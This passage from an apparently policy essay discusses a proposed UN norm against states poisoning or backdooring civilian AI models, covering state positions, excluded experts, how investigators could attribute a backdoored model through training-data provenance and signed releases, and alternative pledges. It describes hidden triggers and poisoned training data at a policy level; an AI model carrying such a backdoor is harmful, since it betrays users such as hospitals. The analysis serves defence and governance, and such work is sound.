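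**The United States** has long preferred voluntary norms to a new treaty, but it distrusts international bodies that deal with AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States totally rejected efforts by such bodies to assert centralised control over AI. A promise not to sabotage civilian models would not give any international body control over American developers, but Washington might still fear that it would lead to talks on regulation. Some US military lawyers also want to keep the option of poisoning models.

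**The European Union** wants to carry out the eleven norms. In its statement on norms, the EU described its overview of the laws and institutions it uses to implement each one, and invited other states to share their own experience. It asked the thematic groups to apply the norms to specific problems, such as ransomware, and to use a draft checklist of practical steps as their main reference.

Developing countries hold different positions. The African Group emphasised training, funding and practical help. Kiribati wanted states to "consolidate before we expand", because small delegations cannot follow an endless list of topics. Pakistan asked for clear commitments that hospitals, energy and water would be off limits in peace and war, while Cuba wanted a binding treaty. Türkiye suggested voluntary norms for the responsible development and deployment of powerful AI models, which would guide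 those who build models rather than those who attack them. Armenia was open to additional norms where appropriate.

The international lawyer Fan Yang said at a webinar summarised by Digital Watch (2025) that most states have mixed feelings and could trade one demand for another, and that the idea of two fixed camps is misleading. A bargain on AI might combine a ban on hidden tampering with free testing tools for poorer countries. This would give the African Group and Kiribati a practical benefit, but it would not satisfy a government that insists on a treaty.

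### Experts kept outside the room

States blocked 50 of the 92 outside organisations that applied to attend, according to EU Cyber Direct. Under the rules reproduced by UNODA, a single state can block an organisation without explaining why. A joint statement published by Global Partners Digital (2026) called the number of objections unprecedented. Italy complained that Russia had objected to four organisations. Estonia, with the EU's support, blocked the Russian company Positive Technologies, accusing it of supporting Russian cyber operations.

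The exclusions matter for AI because companies and researchers hold most of the evidence about poisoned models. South Africa's 2024 remark about a norm against attacks on AI systems also came out of a consultation with non-governmental participants. Excluded organisations can still send written comments, and the chair has set up a pool of experts for the thematic groups. But states disagree about how freely those groups may invite people whom the plenary has rejected. China wants states to choose the topics first and then find experts on them, which would make it harder for experts to raise a threat that governments had overlooked.

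### Tying a poisoned model to a state

If investigators discovered the backdoor aimed at the health ministry, they would first have to find the training data that caused the model's hidden behaviour, then identify who published or altered that data, and connect that person to a government. Under the draft ban, they would also need evidence of that government's knowledge or intent.

The model itself provides only weak clues. If the backdoor sends files to a foreign server, investigators can ask who rented it. They can also ask who benefits from the behaviour, but someone could design a trigger to frame a rival. Domain registrations, payments and account logins are better evidence because they may lead to a contractor. The strongest evidence would probably come from outside the AI system, such as intercepted messages, a defector or leaked contracts. For example, the leaked papers from the Social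 Design Agency revealed plans to influence chatbots that no one could have proved from the chatbots' answers.

An ordinary intrusion is usually easier to trace than a poisoned web page. When the security company FireEye discovered corrupted updates from the American software firm SolarWinds in December 2020, investigators could examine the company's systems and the attackers' code. The United States publicly blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service four months later. A developer may collect a poisoned page months before releasing the model trained on it, and the attacker may wait years to use the trigger. By then, hosting companies may have deleted their logs and the attacker may have abandoned the accounts. An archive such as Common Crawl might still hold the page and its collection date, but not the author's name.

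Shared data increases the number of possible suspects, because anyone can publish a page that a crawler collects, while only a limited number of people can reach a software company's build system. Even a complete public record of contributions may not be enough to identify who was responsible. In 2024 an engineer discovered a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool used in many Linux systems. Someone using the name Jia Tan had contributed to the project for more than two years before adding it. The contributions were public, yet no government is known to have publicly named who was responsible.

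Shared data can help investigators trace a backdoor to its source. If the same backdoor appears in three companies' models and the companies have only one dataset in common, that dataset is probably the source. To make this comparison, the companies would need records of what they trained on. A useful provenance record would list each document's source, collection date and hash, and the developer would keep the original copy for several years. Companies have reasons to resist keeping such records, which could reveal trade secrets and help authors sue over copyright.

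Signed releases can also narrow the search. If the backdoor is in the file that the developer signed, someone introduced it before the release, but if it is only in copies on a hub, someone changed those copies later. Researchers can also search for the documents behind a model's answer. OLMoTrace, a tool Ai2 released in 2025, finds passages in the training data of Ai2's models that match the models' output word for word. A match does not prove that those documents caused the behaviour, and the tool works only where the training data is searchable.

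Governments could share the rest of the work. The UN already has a directory of national contact points, and EU Cyber Direct hopes states will turn it into a working tool for crisis communication. A victim could use it to ask another country to preserve a hosting company's logs, although the request might warn the attacker if that country was responsible. Cuba wants the multilateral system to determine the origin of attacks impartially. There is a precedent in the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, whose member states voted in 2018 to let it identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. Russia opposed that decision, so a similar body would have little chance in a forum that requires consensus.

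An independent team could still be useful without naming the perpetrator. At the 2025 webinar, Yang observed that victims tend to exaggerate the harm and perpetrators tend to minimise it. Experts from several countries could test the model, publish the trigger and estimate how many users it had affected. Their findings would also help governments choose a response. The EU says its diplomatic response should be proportionate to an attack's scale, duration and impact, among other factors. A backdoor discovered while dormant has had almost no impact, so the EU would have to judge what the backdoor could have done.

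### The objection that norms bind only the law-abiding

The sceptics complain that hostile states ignore voluntary norms while law-abiding ones give up a useful weapon, and the history of the eleven norms includes a strong example. On 23 December 2015, the day the General Assembly called on states to be guided by those norms, hackers cut electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. The United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. Russia was one of the 20 states whose experts had drafted the norms. At the July 2026 plenary, Britain attributed a recent attempted attack on Poland's energy infrastructure to Russian intelligence and said it could have left up to 500,000 people without power in winter.

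In a 1998 article, the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink described three stages in how international norms form. Campaigners first persuade some states to adopt a norm. Once enough have done so, others follow, partly to protect their reputation. Eventually most governments take the norm for granted. Other states rarely begin to follow before about a third of all states have adopted the norm, which would now mean around 64. Some states also matter more than others, because the norm cannot achieve its purpose without them.

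On this account, a norm's standing after an early violation depends on whether other governments condemn the violation and whether the violator denies the act or defends it as legitimate. The violation alone does not show that the norm has failed. Finnemore and Duncan Hollis, a legal scholar, later argued that public accusations can help build cyber norms by showing what a community will not accept. The week before the July plenary, the EU and Britain imposed joint sanctions on Russian officers and associated groups. The EU then told the plenary that using proxies for cyberattacks went against the UN norms.

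This reply is less convincing for poisoning than for attacks on power grids. It is hard to accuse a state without a visible event and a plausible culprit, and a good backdoor leaves neither. The states whose support matters most include those that could poison models at scale, such as the United States, China and Russia, and a third of UN members could sign without them.

The norm could still affect what governments do before an operation begins. A legal adviser could cite it when an agency asked for permission, and a developer could cite it when refusing an order to hide a backdoor. It might mainly restrain countries that already take their commitments seriously, as the sceptics say, but some of those countries have very capable intelligence services. Their restraint would benefit other states that use the same data, even if the restrained countries' armed forces saw it as a disadvantage.

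An agreement between the American and Chinese presidents in September 2015 shows the promise and limits of such commitments. The two governments agreed not to hack for trade secrets to benefit their companies. FireEye reported the next year that intrusions by Chinese groups had fallen sharply, but the decline had begun in 2014, before the agreement. Washington had also charged Chinese officers and threatened sanctions. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking its promise. The agreement may have reinforced a change that pressure had already started, but it did not make the change permanent.

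### Other routes to a commitment

Supporters do not have to wait for every state to agree. Each alternative gives up something that a UN norm would provide.

| Route | Who must agree | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| New norm in the Global Mechanism | Every participating state | It would apply to all states | Any state can block it |
| Declaration like the Paris Call | Those who choose to sign | Developers, hubs and civil society can join | Likely attackers can stay out |
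| Pledge by a few states | The states concerned | It can be precise and quick | Others may dismiss it as a private club |
| Guidance on existing norms | Every state for a UN text, or one state for its own | It needs no new norm | The present norms say little about a state's own backdoors |

A declaration open to companies would suit AI because hubs and developers control much of what needs protecting. They could promise to keep provenance records and report tampering, and states could promise not to tamper. But Russia and China could stay out, as they did with the Paris Call.

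A few capable states could instead make a narrower pledge and invite others to support it. The United States did this in April 2022, when it promised not to conduct destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles. That December, 155 states voted for a General Assembly resolution calling on all states to do the same, with Russia and China among the nine against. Other countries can usually detect such a test because it leaves debris in orbit, but they would have no comparable way to check a promise not to poison models.

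Talks among small groups of states also cause resentment. Brazil told the plenary that talks outside the UN on ransomware, AI and intrusive tools should move into the Mechanism, because discussions among like-minded states lose effectiveness and legitimacy. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs also rejects "small-circle governance". A pledge that included both the United States and China would largely avoid this criticism but would be the hardest to obtain.

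Guidance on the existing norms has the best prospects in the short term. In the July 2025 talks, delegations from Africa, Europe and the Pacific preferred to implement those norms rather than develop new ones, according to Digital Watch's *Agenda item 5* (2025). Guidance would also fit Switzerland's view that the norms already cover AI. The draft checklist could cover whether a government tests the models it buys for hidden functions and whether it forbids its own agencies from planting them. The second item would go beyond the usual reading of norm I, so some states would probably call it a new norm presented as guidance. A government could avoid the veto by publishing the same interpretation as its own policy.

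The first thematic group could test whether a new norm is needed. The Netherlands and Nigeria both want to use scenarios in the groups, and a backdoor in a model used by hospitals in many countries would suit a group concerned with critical infrastructure. Governments would have to say whom they would call, what evidence they would share and whether they thought the attacker had broken an existing norm. If most thought so, they could record that view in guidance. If they found that no norm clearly applied, supporters of a new one would have a much stronger case than they had in July.
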